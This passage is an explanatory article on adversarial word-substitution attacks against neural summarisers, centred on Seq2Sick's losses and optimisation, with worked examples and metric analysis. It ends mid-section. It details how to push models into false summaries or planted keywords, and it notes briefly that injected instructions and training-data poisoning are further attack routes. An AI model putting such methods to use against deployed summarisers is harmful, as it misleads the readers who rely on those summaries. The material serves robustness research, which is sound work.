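# Adversarial attacks on text summarisation, including Seq2Sick, and how their success is measured

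## How summarisers work and what it means to attack one

A text summariser is a model that turns a document into a shorter text giving its main content. An adversarial attack on a summariser is a small, deliberate change to the document that greatly changes the summary. Ideally, the altered document still means the same thing to a human reader, so a change in meaning cannot explain the new summary. Researchers use these attacks to find out how much a model depends on wording that should not matter.

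*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a news story in which Barack Obama, before a midterm election, implores voters to support "his government's economic policies". A summariser built on BART, a language model from Facebook, produced the summary "obama says voters should back his economic policies". When the researchers replaced "government" with "party", a loose synonym, the summary became "obama urges voters to back gop economic policies". This is false, since the GOP is the Republican party and Obama is a Democrat, and no reader would draw that conclusion from the changed word.

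The source document is the text given to the model, whether or not anyone has altered it. The original summary is what the model produces from the unaltered document, and the attacked summary is what it produces from the altered one. Datasets usually also include a reference summary written by a person.

### Extractive and abstractive summarising

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the document. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) describes the usual formulation, in which the summariser labels each sentence 1 or 0 and joins those labelled 1. An abstractive summariser writes its own text word by word. The survey gives an example of each for a story about the high-wire performer Nik Wallenda. The extractive summary consists of three sentences copied whole, one of which begins with the caption-like words "Tough challenge", which are odd in a summary.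 The abstractive summary opens with who Wallenda is and what the new stunt will be.

Copying keeps a summary close to its source but can make it repetitive or disjointed. An abstractive summary tends to read better but can contain things that are not in the document. The word "gop" is not in the Obama sentence, so a summariser that only copied could not have made that mistake.

### One sentence through an encoder-decoder model

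Until large language models took over, most abstractive summarisers used an encoder to turn the document into numbers and a decoder to turn those numbers into a summary. For example, the model in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015) shortened "russian defense minister ivanov called sunday for the creation of a joint front for ..." to "russia calls for joint front against terrorism".

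The first step is to split the sentence into tokens, the units the model handles. Here each of the 18 tokens is a whole word. Rush and colleagues put everything into lower case and replaced any word that occurred fewer than five times in their data with one shared placeholder. Many later models split unusual words into several tokens instead.

Next the model looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the word, and Rush and colleagues used 200 numbers per word. Training sets these numbers, and words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. Many attacks therefore search for synonyms among the words whose embeddings are closest to that of the original word.

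The encoder then combines the embeddings. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) describes and later attacks a design in which the encoder reads the sentence from left to right. At word $t$ it computes a hidden state $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$ from the word's embedding $x_t$ and the previous state. The decoder uses the state after the last word, here $h_{18}$, as the context $c$ for everything it writes. Rush and colleagues' own model instead uses attention. For each summary word, it takes a new weighted average of the input, with the largest weights on the input words most useful at that point.

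The decoder produces one word at a time. Suppose that it has already written "russia calls for joint front against". From the previous word and the context it computes a logit, a raw score, for every word in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z^{(y)}}}{\sum_v e^{z^{(v)}}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three words, "terrorism", "terror" and "sunday", with logits of 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The headlines in Rush and colleagues' training data contained 69,000 different words.

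The simplest method is greedy search, which picks the most probable word at each step. This can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose "russia" has probability 0.5 as the first word but its best continuation has only 0.3, while "moscow" has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.6. Greedy search picks "russia" and ends up with a pair of probability 0.15, missing the pair with 0.24. Beam search keeps the best few partial summaries at every step and extends all of them, so with two places in the beam it finds the better pair. In Rush and colleagues' tests, beam search raised the score on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap explained below, from 26.7 to 28.5.

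Each word the model chooses affects its choice of the next, so altering one input word can change much of the summary if it changes an early choice between two almost equally likely words.

### Summaries from a prompt

BART and similar models from around 2020 keep the encoder and decoder, but researchers train them first on large amounts of general text and then on pairs of documents and summaries. Zhang and colleagues date the next stage from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020. A general language model needs no special training to summarise. A user enters an instruction such as "Summarise this article in two sentences", followed by the article, and the model continues the text with a summary.

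A summariser that follows instructions still turns tokens into embeddings, computes logits and produces one token after another. But the instruction and the document now enter the model together as text, so an attacker can write a competing instruction into the document, which was not an option with older summarisers.

### What the attacker knows and how much may change

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. From the gradient, the attacker can tell how a small change to each number in each word's embedding would affect a chosen score, such as the probability of the original summary. The attacker can then choose the changes most likely to lower that probability. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. The attacker submits altered documents, compares the summaries, and tries again. Attacks on commercial models over the internet are usually black-box.

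The budget limits how much of the document an attack may alter. Chen and colleagues state the whole task as a problem of this form:

$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; -\log P(y \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\hat{x}, x) \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the document, $\hat{x}$ its altered version and $y$ the summary the model should give. $R$ measures the size of the change, for instance as a number of words, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The attack aims to make the right summary as improbable as possible while keeping the change within the budget. Their budget was one word for single-sentence inputs and 5% of tokens for full news articles, which still allows changes to about 35 words in a 700-word article.

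Poisoning is a different kind of attack because it corrupts the model rather than the document. The attacker plants harmful examples in the data the model learns from.

### Why images are easier to attack

Much early work on adversarial examples dealt with image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Cheng and colleagues point to two features of text-to-text models that make adversarial examples harder to create.

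A picture consists of numbers, so an attacker can make every pixel brighter or darker by an amount too small for a person to notice. An attacker can't change words this way. No word lies one per cent of the way from "attorney" to "barrister", and if an attacker moves the embedding of "attorney" a little, the new point will almost certainly not match any word. The attacker has to replace whole words instead. Each replacement is visible, and one bad choice can change what the sentence means, so attackers try to alter as few words as possible.

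The other difficulty is the number of possible outputs. If a model chooses from a short list of labels, it is obvious when an attack has worked. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier of film reviews that switched from positive to negative when "spotless" replaced "perfect" in a line praising an actor's performance. That classifier had two possible outputs, whereas a summariser with a vocabulary of 69,000 words can produce about $5 \times 10^{38}$ different eight-word strings. Forcing it to produce one exact string is nearly impossible, but getting a different string is often trivial, because changing a single "the" in the summary is enough. The attacker has to choose a goal between these extremes.

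A summary leaves out most of the document, so changing an unimportant sentence may have no effect on the summary. Chen and colleagues mention this added obstacle to attacking summarisers. The attacker has to find the words on which the summary depends.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a software library by Morris and colleagues, rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable components. It divides every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method, a division that is useful well beyond the library.

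In an invented example, the document is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old harbour bridge for repairs until spring." The original summary is "council closes harbour bridge for repairs".

The goal is a test of whether the attack has succeeded. Suppose the attack succeeds if at most two of the six words in the original summary remain in the attacked summary. The attacker can also use the number of remaining words to measure progress during the attack.

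The constraints rule out unacceptable changes. Here the attack can change only one word, which can't be a function word such as "the", and the replacement must have the same part of speech and a similar embedding. Other attacks also compare the whole text before and after the change using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single embedding.

The transformation generates candidates. For each word, this attack proposes the five nearest words in a table of embeddings. It proposes "shut" for "close" and "renovations" for "repairs", along with less suitable words that the constraints will remove. Another transformation might swap two neighbouring letters, or replace a character with a homoglyph, which looks the same but has a different code.

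The search method determines what the attack tries and in what order. A common choice is to delete each word in turn and start with the one whose deletion changes the summary most. The document has nine words that are not function words, so the ranking takes nine runs of the summariser and the replacements take at most 45 more. Suppose the replacement "shut" gives "council shuts harbour bridge for repairs". Five words of the original summary remain, so the attack continues. The replacement "renovations" then gives "city backs harbour renovation plan". Only "harbour" remains and the summary no longer mentions the closure, so the attack has met its goal.

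This attack is black-box, but using gradients to propose the replacements would make it white-box without changing the other three parts. The four-part scheme also makes omissions easy to spot. For example, Morris and colleagues' black-box version of Seq2Sick has only one constraint, a ban on replacing function words. It draws its replacements from embeddings that favour synonyms, but it does not check whether the finished document still means the same.

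### Measuring overlap with ROUGE and BLEU

Most researchers measure how far two summaries differ using one of two older scores. Both were designed to compare a model's output with human-written text. Studies of attacks use them for that and to compare the attacked summary with the original summary.

ROUGE counts shared words and word sequences. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. For example, "council closes harbour bridge for repairs" and "council shuts harbour bridge for repairs" share five of their six words, so ROUGE-1 is 5/6, or 0.83. They share three of five adjacent pairs, so ROUGE-2 is 0.60. When the texts differ in length, recall (the share of the first text's words found in the second) differs from precision (the share of the second's found in the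 first), and the usual ROUGE figure is the harmonic mean of the two. As Zhang and colleagues note, ROUGE gives no credit for synonyms. It also does not distinguish synonyms from opposites, so replacing "shuts" with "opens" in the example would leave the scores unchanged.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). It is based on precision, with a correction for repetition. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", a candidate consisting of "the" seven times would have perfect precision if every match counted. BLEU counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so the precision falls to 2/7. It makes the same calculation for sequences of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four results, and lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than its reference.

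For the "closes" and "shuts" pair, the four precisions are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their product is 1/12, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.54. If "closes" is kept and "bridge" is replaced with "crossing", the new word falls in the middle, where every four-word sequence includes it. The last precision is then zero, so this harmless synonym lowers BLEU from 1 to 0. Papineni and colleagues knew that a single zero precision would make the geometric mean zero, but they expected this to be extremely rare because they meant BLEU for whole test collections. They also warned that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgement. Some software adjusts the calculation to soften the effect of zeros, but a study that applies BLEU to one short summary at a time is still using it for something it wasn't designed to do.

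### The datasets

Five collections of news text recur in this research, and they differ greatly in length.

| Dataset | Source document | Average input | Reference summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | first sentence of a news article | 31 words | headline, 8 words |
| DUC-2003 and DUC-2004 | first sentence of a news article | 36 words | about 14 words |
| XSum | BBC article | 431 words | one sentence, 23 words |
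| CNN/DailyMail | news article | 811 words | 56 words |
| Multi-News | 2 to 10 articles on one event | 2,103 words in total | 264 words |

The Gigaword figures come from Rush and colleagues and the DUC input length from Cheng and colleagues. Chen and colleagues put Gigaword inputs at 70 words and a one-word budget at 1% of the input. The other two groups report less than half that length, so the budget is probably nearer 3%. DUC, a series of summarisation contests, also has a version with whole sets of articles as input. *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019), the source of the table's last two rows, gives that version an average of 4,636 words. Counts for CNN/DailyMail also vary. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) gives separate figures for the dataset's two halves, which work out at about 690 words overall.

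Narayan and colleagues built XSum because summarisers could score well on existing news datasets by copying from the article. In DailyMail, only 17% of the words in reference summaries are new, meaning they do not appear in the article, and a program that copies the first four sentences scores 40.7 on ROUGE-1. In XSum, 36% of the words are new, and a program that copies the first sentence scores 16.3.

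## How Seq2Sick states its goals as loss functions

A gradient-based attack needs its goal expressed as a number that responds to small changes in the embeddings. The test in the harbour bridge example, whether at most two of the six original words remain, doesn't work because most small changes to an embedding leave the summary unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which way to move. But the logits usually shift a little even when the summary stays the same.

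Seq2Sick therefore builds its goals from logits. Cheng and colleagues, at UCLA, JD AI Research and IBM Research, released the method in 2018 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2020. The name is a pun on "seq2seq", short for sequence-to-sequence, a term for models that turn one text into another. The researchers used the method against translation models as well as summarisers. It looks for a solution to this problem:

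$$\min_{\delta} \; L(X + \delta) + \lambda R(\delta)$$

$X$ stands for the embeddings of the words in the source document and $\delta$ for the changes to them. $R$ again measures the size of the changes. $L$ is the loss, a score that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. A smaller $\lambda$ makes success more likely but allows larger changes. The method also has to alter few words and ensure that each new embedding belongs to a real word, but only $L$ expresses the attacker's goal.

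Cheng and colleagues try either to change the word at every position of the summary or to make chosen keywords appear in it. Both goals are harder than that of an untargeted attack, which succeeds if even one unimportant word changes. They left out the untargeted attack because their method easily succeeds at it every time, and they cite an earlier attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues that already succeeded on 76% of summaries by changing one input word.

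Four of the five Seq2Sick researchers had already worked out much of the mathematics for attacks on image captioning. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Show-and-Fool, a method for attacking a captioner, which is a model that writes a sentence describing an image. For 95.8% of 1,000 images, Show-and-Fool made the captioner write an exact caption chosen by the attacker. The researchers took these target captions from the model's own output for other images, so each was a sentence the model could write. Seq2Sick's keyword loss comes almost directly from Show-and-Fool, although Seq2Sick doesn't include the goal of producing an exact output.

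### The non-overlapping loss

Let $s_t$ be the word at position $t$ of the original summary, and let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the logit that the model gives to vocabulary word $y$ at that position after the attacker has altered the document. The original word loses its place if some other word has a higher logit:

$$z_t^{(s_t)} < \max_{y \ne s_t} z_t^{(y)}$$

The non-overlapping attack requires this at all $M$ positions of the original summary. Subtracting the right side from the left gives a gap, which is positive while the original word is still on top and negative once a rival has overtaken it. The loss adds up these gaps but lets none of them count for less than $-\epsilon$:

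$$L_{\text{non-overlapping}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \ne s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a margin, not the budget it denoted earlier. Cheng and colleagues call the loss "hinge-like". Each term decreases linearly as the gap shrinks, then stays flat once it reaches $-\epsilon$.

This hypothetical example uses only the first two words of "council closes harbour bridge for repairs", with $\epsilon$ set to 0.5. For the altered document, "council" has a logit of 6.2 and the highest-scoring alternative, "city", has 5.4, a gap of 0.8. At the second position, "closes" has 4.1 and "backs" has 5.0, a gap of −0.9. The first term is 0.8, the second is limited to $-\epsilon$, or −0.5, and the loss is their sum, 0.3.

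The floor keeps the attack from wasting effort on words it has already displaced. If the next change to the document pushes the second gap down to −3 and leaves the first at 0.8, the total without a floor would drop from −0.1 to −2.2, even though "council" is still in place. With the floor, the loss stays at 0.3, and only a change that weakens "council" can lower it. Once "city" leads by 0.5, both terms are at the floor and the loss reaches its minimum of −1.

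The loss can be negative even when the attack has failed. In a six-word summary, five terms of −0.5 and one of 0.8 add up to −1.7, yet one original word survives. A surviving word contributes at least zero and the other five words at least −2.5 in total, so only a loss below −2.5 guarantees that all six have been replaced in their original positions. The formula is also weaker than the goal the researchers describe in words, an output that shares no words with the original, because a replaced word can reappear at a different position.

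A loss based on probabilities instead of logits would have very small gradients when the model gives a word a probability near 1. At a probability of 0.999, a slight change in the word's logit changes the probability by only about a thousandth as much, so the gradient is close to zero where the attack is furthest from its goal. The gap between two logits has no such flat region above the floor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of loss on their captioner and got similar results. They cite earlier work by Carlini and Wagner on image classifiers, where logits gave better adversarial examples, particularly against models with a defence that hides useful gradients.

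### The targeted keyword loss

A summary can keep much the same meaning even if every word changes. The targeted keyword attack gives the attacker some control over the new content. Cheng and colleagues give the example of translating into German a sentence about a policeman who helps protesters keep an assembly in order. If the attacker can get "verhaftet" (arrests) into the output in place of "hilft" (helps), the policeman arrests the protesters in the translation.

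For a keyword $k$ to appear at position $t$, its logit there must be higher than every other word's. The gap is therefore the other way round, the best rival's logit minus the keyword's. The attacker doesn't mind where the keyword appears, so the loss uses only the position with the smallest hinge term:

$$L = \min_{t} \; \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \ne k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

If the gaps at three positions are 2.3, 0.4 and 1.7, the loss is 0.4 and its gradient comes only from the second position. If a change to the document then makes the gaps 2.0, 0.9 and 0.6, the attack continues at the third position. Adding up the three gaps instead would push the model towards writing the keyword three times.

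With several keywords, the loss is the sum of each keyword's minimum, since the attack succeeds only if all of them appear. A sum also allows the attack to insert some keywords when it can't insert them all. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to insert three keywords into image captions, they failed for 4% of images, but those captions still contained 1.1 to 1.6 of the keywords on average, depending on how heavily the attack weighted its loss.

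In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) also choose the position with the smallest logit gap afresh at every step. At that position they replace the hinge with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the keyword's probability, which keeps falling as that probability rises. When they fixed the position in advance, their success rate fell sharply.

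When they ran Seq2Sick on the same translation models, it inserted the French word for "war" in 87% of cases and the German word in 27%, compared with 99% and 84% for the new attack. The hinge loss may not be the cause of the difference, because the new attack also measures similarity with a language model's embeddings and, after a failure, tries again with a weaker penalty on changes.

### Keyword collision and the mask

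Two keywords can compete for the same position. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this "keyword collision". In their example, "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second words of a caption, which can begin "A dog" or "A cat" but not both.

Suppose an attacker wants "police" and "protest" in a three-word summary, with a margin of 0.5. In the gaps below, a negative number means the keyword has the highest score.

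| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "police" | 1.4 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| "protest" | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Both keywords have their smallest gap at position 2, where "police" has the highest logit and "protest" the second highest. The loss is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. Raising the logit of "protest" by 0.1 would reduce its gap to 0.1, but it would also reduce the lead of "police" to 0.1, so the loss would still be 0. The gradient with respect to these logits is therefore zero, and the attack is stuck with only one keyword in the summary. It should instead raise the logit of "protest" at position 3.

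The solution is a mask that removes occupied positions from the search. In Show-and-Fool, if the top word at a position is one of the *other* keywords, the mask replaces the hinge term there with a very large number. "Protest" can then no longer use position 2, but "police" still can. The terms become −0.2 for "police" and 0.9 for "protest", and the gradient of the "protest" term leads towards position 3.

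Cheng and colleagues print a slightly different rule, in which $K$ is the set of all the keywords:

$$m_t(x) = \begin{cases} +\infty & \text{if } \arg\max_i z_t^{(i)} \in K \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This has no exception for the keyword that occupies the position. Taken literally, it also closes position 2 to "police", whose smallest remaining gap is 1.4, at position 1. The attack would then try to place the word a second time.

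| Rule | Term for "police" | Term for "protest" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Show-and-Fool's mask | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Seq2Sick's mask as printed | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The printed rule also has stranger consequences. Suppose that "protest" reaches the top at position 3 and the gaps at position 1 stay the same. Both keywords are now in place, but positions 2 and 3 are closed to both, so the loss rises from 2.3 to 1.4 + 1.9 = 3.3, and complete success would score worse than partial success. The loss would also have no term to keep a placed keyword in the summary, so the next change to the document could remove it. The margin would have no effect either, because every position still open has some other word on top and therefore a gap of at least zero.

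This is probably a slip in the notation. The 2020 paper explains the formula by saying that the attack considers other positions for the "remaining keywords", which implies that a keyword already in place stays where it is, as in Show-and-Fool. The results also suggest this. The printed algorithm runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the last document, so under the literal rule it would often lose a keyword it had already placed, yet the attack almost always succeeded in inserting a single keyword. The program must either have exempted placed keywords or have stopped as soon as the summary contained them. The black-box version in TextAttack doesn't show which, because it implements only the non-overlapping goal.

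### What the margin trades off

The margin also comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers, whose loss is a single hinge term with a margin named $\kappa$. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), explains that when $\kappa$ is zero, the attack stops as soon as the target label is barely ahead, so a further slight change to the picture may restore the old label. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) still sets $\kappa$ to zero.

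For Seq2Sick, Cheng and colleagues expect a larger margin to give a more confident output and a higher success rate, but also to require more iterations and a longer running time. Show-and-Fool reports some measurements of a similar trade-off. Chen, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images for one captioner and tested them on a second one with a different design. With the heaviest weight on the loss, raising the margin from 1 to 5 increased the ROUGE score between the second model's captions and the attacker's target from 0.465 to 0.502, while the average change to the image grew from about 4.5 to 11. Raising the margin to 10 roughly doubled the change to the image but increased ROUGE only to 0.507. The two models' captions for the same unaltered image scored just 0.604 against each other, so there was limited room for improvement.

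A larger change to an image can go unnoticed. In a document, reaching a larger margin may require replacing another word, so the measurements on images probably understate how much a larger margin alters a text.

### From logits to the finished summary

Both losses score logits at fixed positions, but those logits depend on the preceding words of the summary, which the attacker has to supply. Suppose the attacker supplies the original summary, and the altered document makes "backs" more likely than "closes" after "council". If the altered document also makes the model begin with "city" instead of "council", those logits no longer apply. The most likely word after "city" may well be "closes" again, so every term of the loss can be negative while an original word remains in the summary.

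Show-and-Fool deals with this by updating the supplied words. It starts with the original caption, then reruns the captioner after every five steps and supplies the new caption instead. Cheng and colleagues' definition of the loss refers only to the logits of the adversarial example and does not specify which previous words to supply.

Beam search creates a second mismatch. The losses compare words one position at a time, but Cheng and colleagues' summariser kept the five best partial summaries and chose among whole sequences. In the earlier beam search example, the finished summary began with "moscow" although "russia" was the most likely first word. If the attacker's keyword had been "russia", its hinge term would have been negative even though the summary didn't contain it.

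A margin can make up for this in some cases. A lead of $\epsilon$ in logits makes a word $e^{\epsilon}$ times as probable as its closest rival, which is 1.6 times for a margin of 0.5 and 2.7 times for a margin of 1. The best continuation of "moscow" was twice as probable as that of "russia", so "russia" would have to be more than twice as probable as "moscow" to win. If the continuations kept their probabilities, a margin of 1 would be enough but 0.5 would not. An attacker can't know the necessary margin in advance, because it depends on continuations that the loss does not compare. Sadrizadeh and colleagues avoid guessing by producing the actual translation after each round of changes and stopping only when it contains the keyword.

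## How Seq2Sick turns gradients into word changes

An attacker can lower either Seq2Sick loss by moving the embeddings of the document's words a little at a time, but then has to turn the moved embeddings back into real words. The simplest method moves them freely until the loss is low enough, then replaces each one with the word whose embedding is nearest. Other researchers had used this method against text classifiers. When Cheng and colleagues tried it with the targeted keyword attack on 100 Gigaword sentences, it failed every time.

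### Why the nearest word can be far away

Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the "curse of dimensionality", the tendency of points with many coordinates to lie far apart. If 50,000 words were spread evenly over a square map, they would fill a grid of about 224 by 224 cells, one word per cell, so every point would be close to some word. But one of the two summarisers they attacked used embeddings of 300 numbers. Splitting each of the 300 axes in half gives $2^{300}$ cells, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so 50,000 words leave practically all of them empty.

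The summariser computes logits for any point in the embedding space, including points far from every word. Unconstrained optimisation can therefore end at such a point because the keyword has a very high logit there. Rounding to the nearest word then moves the embedding a long way in a direction unrelated to the loss, and usually does this to many words at once.

Short moves also fail, because rounding restores the original word. If the nearest neighbour of "attorney" is at a distance of 4, for example, any move shorter than 2 ends closer to "attorney" than to any other word.

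The same mismatch complicates adversarial training, where developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes a method that lets each embedding move only in combinations of the directions towards its nearest neighbours. This makes the changes easier to interpret, but the moved embedding may still not match any word. That is acceptable in training, but an attacker has to submit a document made of real words.

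### The full objective

Seq2Sick's full objective has three terms and a constraint:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1 G(\delta) + \lambda_2 D(\delta)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_i + \delta_i \in W \quad \text{for every } i$$

The two penalties, $G$ and $D$, are sums over all the words of the document:

$$G(\delta) = \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 \qquad\qquad D(\delta) = \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2$$

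Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the document's $i$-th word, $\delta_i$ is the change to that embedding, and $W$ is the set of embeddings of all words in the summariser's input vocabulary. The double bars with a subscript 2 mean ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates.

The first term is the loss for either the non-overlapping or the targeted keyword attack. The second, known as group lasso, adds up the lengths of the changes and keeps most words unchanged. The third adds up the distances from the moved embeddings to their nearest real words. Cheng and colleagues confusingly call this distance penalty "gradient regularization". In their keyword experiments, they set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1.

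Seq2Sick addresses the 100 failures by requiring every embedding to belong to a real word. It enforces this constraint with projected gradient descent, which rounds to the nearest words after every step instead of once at the end. Each new gradient is therefore computed on a document that the attacker could submit, and later steps can correct a bad replacement.

### Why group lasso leaves most words alone

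Attacks on images often penalise the squared length of the change, which favours many small changes over one large one. Suppose an attack on a 30-word sentence needs changes with a total length of 6. If it moves one word's vector by 6, the squared penalty is 36. If it moves all 30 vectors by 0.2, the penalty is $30 \times 0.04 = 1.2$. Group lasso adds the lengths without squaring them, so its penalty is 6 in both cases. Spreading the change doesn't reduce this penalty, so the attack does best by moving the few words that lower the loss most per unit of length.

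Mairal's lecture slides *Optimization for Sparse Estimation* (2013) illustrate the difference with springs. A spring holds an object above the ground. If a second spring pulls the object down, its pull weakens as the object descends and would be zero at ground level, so the object always comes to rest above the ground. A weight in place of the second spring pulls equally hard at every height, so a heavy enough weight brings the object all the way down.

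The height of the object corresponds to the length of a word's change, and the ground to no change at all. Suppose the attack loss proposes a change $u$, and the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that minimises half the squared distance to $u$ plus a penalty of weight $\mu$. The solutions are:

$$\text{squared penalty } \mu\|\delta\|_2^2: \quad \delta = \frac{u}{1+2\mu}$$

$$\text{group lasso } \mu\|\delta\|_2: \quad \delta = \max\Big\{0,\; 1-\frac{\mu}{\|u\|_2}\Big\}\,u$$

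The squared penalty divides every change by the same number, so nonzero changes stay nonzero. Group lasso shortens each change by $\mu$, or sets it to exactly zero if it is shorter than $\mu$. *Adaptive Three Operator Splitting* (2018) gives the group lasso formula and credits the proof to Yuan and Lin (2006).

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a squared penalty would change most of the input words. This doesn't quite follow from the formula, because rounding restores any word that has moved only a short way. But replacing too many words is a known weakness of nearest-word methods. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises an earlier method of this kind for treating all tokens as equally vulnerable and replacing them all, which produces "word-salad outputs".

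Group lasso treats all the numbers in one word's embedding as a group and resets either all of them or none. Ordinary lasso penalises each number separately, so it might reset 290 of a word's 300 numbers but leave the embedding changed in the other ten.

Group lasso adds up the distances of the replacements instead of counting them. One replacement at a distance of 6 receives the same penalty as three at a distance of 2, so the attack may change several words to nearby ones instead of changing one word to a distant one.

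### One iteration

With the usual order of operations, one iteration goes as follows, where $\eta$ is the step size:

1. Run the summariser on the current document and compute the gradient $g_i$ of the attack loss with respect to each word's embedding.
2. Take a step against the gradient, since the loss rises in the direction of the gradient: $u_i = \delta_i - \eta g_i$.
3. Shrink each change by the group lasso rule, with a threshold of $\eta\lambda_1$: $v_i = \max\{0,\, 1-\eta\lambda_1/\|u_i\|_2\}\,u_i$.
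4. Find the real word nearest to $x_i + v_i$ and put it in position $i$. The new $\delta_i$ is the difference between its embedding and $x_i$.

In an invented example, the document is "rain delays match" and each embedding has only two numbers. The vocabulary also contains "snow" at (0, 2), "postpones" at (6, 3), "ruins" at (7, 4) and "game" at (6, 8). Both $\eta$ and $\lambda_1$ are 1, so the threshold is 1. No word has changed yet.

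| Word | Embedding | Proposed change | Length | After shrinkage | Length | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rain" | (1, 1) | (−0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0 | "rain" |
| "delays" | (5, 1) | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | "postpones" |
| "match" | (5, 7) | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | "match" |

The change to "rain" is shorter than the threshold and becomes zero. The change to "delays" shrinks from 3 to 2, which puts the new point at (6.2, 2.6). That point is 0.45 from "postpones" and 1.61 from "ruins", so the projection selects "postpones". The change to "match" shrinks to 0.5, but the new point is still closer to "match" than to "game", so the projection keeps "match". The document is now "rain postpones match".

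Without shrinkage, all three words would have changed, producing "snow ruins game". "Rain" would have reached (0.52, 1.64), which is closer to "snow" than to "rain". "Delays" would have ended nearest to "ruins", and "match" nearest to "game".

The step size $\eta$ does not affect whether an unchanged word passes the threshold. The proposed change has length $\eta\|g_i\|_2$ and the threshold is $\eta\lambda_1$, so the word moves only if its gradient is longer than $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1$ set to 1, unchanged words with gradients shorter than 1 stay where they are.

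The step size matters for the projection. "Match" moved 0.5 towards a better position, but rounding returned it to "match", so the next iteration starts from the same word. To change it, a single step has to carry the embedding past the halfway point to another word. If rounding restores every word in the document, the next gradient is the same as the last, and the attack repeats the same step until it runs out of iterations. A larger step is more likely to change the word, but the gradient only describes how the loss changes close to the current embedding and is less reliable over a long jump. The replacement can even raise the loss, because the attack takes the word nearest to the moved point without checking whether it helps.

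The shrinkage in step 3 has a sound theory behind it, but the rounding in step 4 does not. The standard guarantees for projected gradient descent require a convex set, meaning that every point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed. A vocabulary is not convex, since the point midway between "rain" and "snow" is not a word. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010) traces the shrinkage step to the proximal operator, a generalisation of projection onto a convex set that the mathematician Jean-Jacques Moreau introduced in 1962.

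The nearest word may also not be a synonym, because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning. In one of their examples, "among asia's leaders" became "among lynn's leaders". TransFool, a translation attack by Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), also projects after gradient steps, but it uses a language model's embeddings to keep the altered sentence fluent and close to the original in meaning.

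### Errors in the printed algorithm

Cheng and colleagues' Algorithm 1 would not work as printed. For each word, it sets the change $\delta_i$ to zero and then tests whether the length of $\delta_i$ is greater than $\eta\lambda_1$. Zero is never greater than a positive threshold, so the shrinkage line never runs and every earlier change is lost. In the example, the change from "delays" to "postpones" is (1, 2), with a length of 2.24. The shrinkage rule would reduce the length to 1.24, while the printed algorithm reduces it to zero. Cheng and colleagues probably meant to set the new change to zero unless the old one was longer than the threshold, and used the same symbol for both.

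The next line adds the gradient:

$$y^{r+1} = \delta^r + \eta \cdot \nabla_\delta L(x + \delta^r)$$

Minimising the loss requires a minus sign here. With the plus sign, "delays" would move from (5, 1) to (3.2, −1.4), directly away from "postpones", and the loss would rise. The attack usually succeeded, so the experimental code must have subtracted the gradient or defined the loss with the opposite sign.

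Even with both errors corrected, Algorithm 1 shrinks the changes before it takes the gradient step, which is an unusual order. An unchanged word has nothing to shrink, so it would move by the full gradient step and then be projected without any shrinking. The first iteration of the example would again give "snow ruins game". Group lasso could shrink changes from earlier iterations but could not prevent new ones.

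The usual proximal form takes the gradient step first and then shrinks the result:

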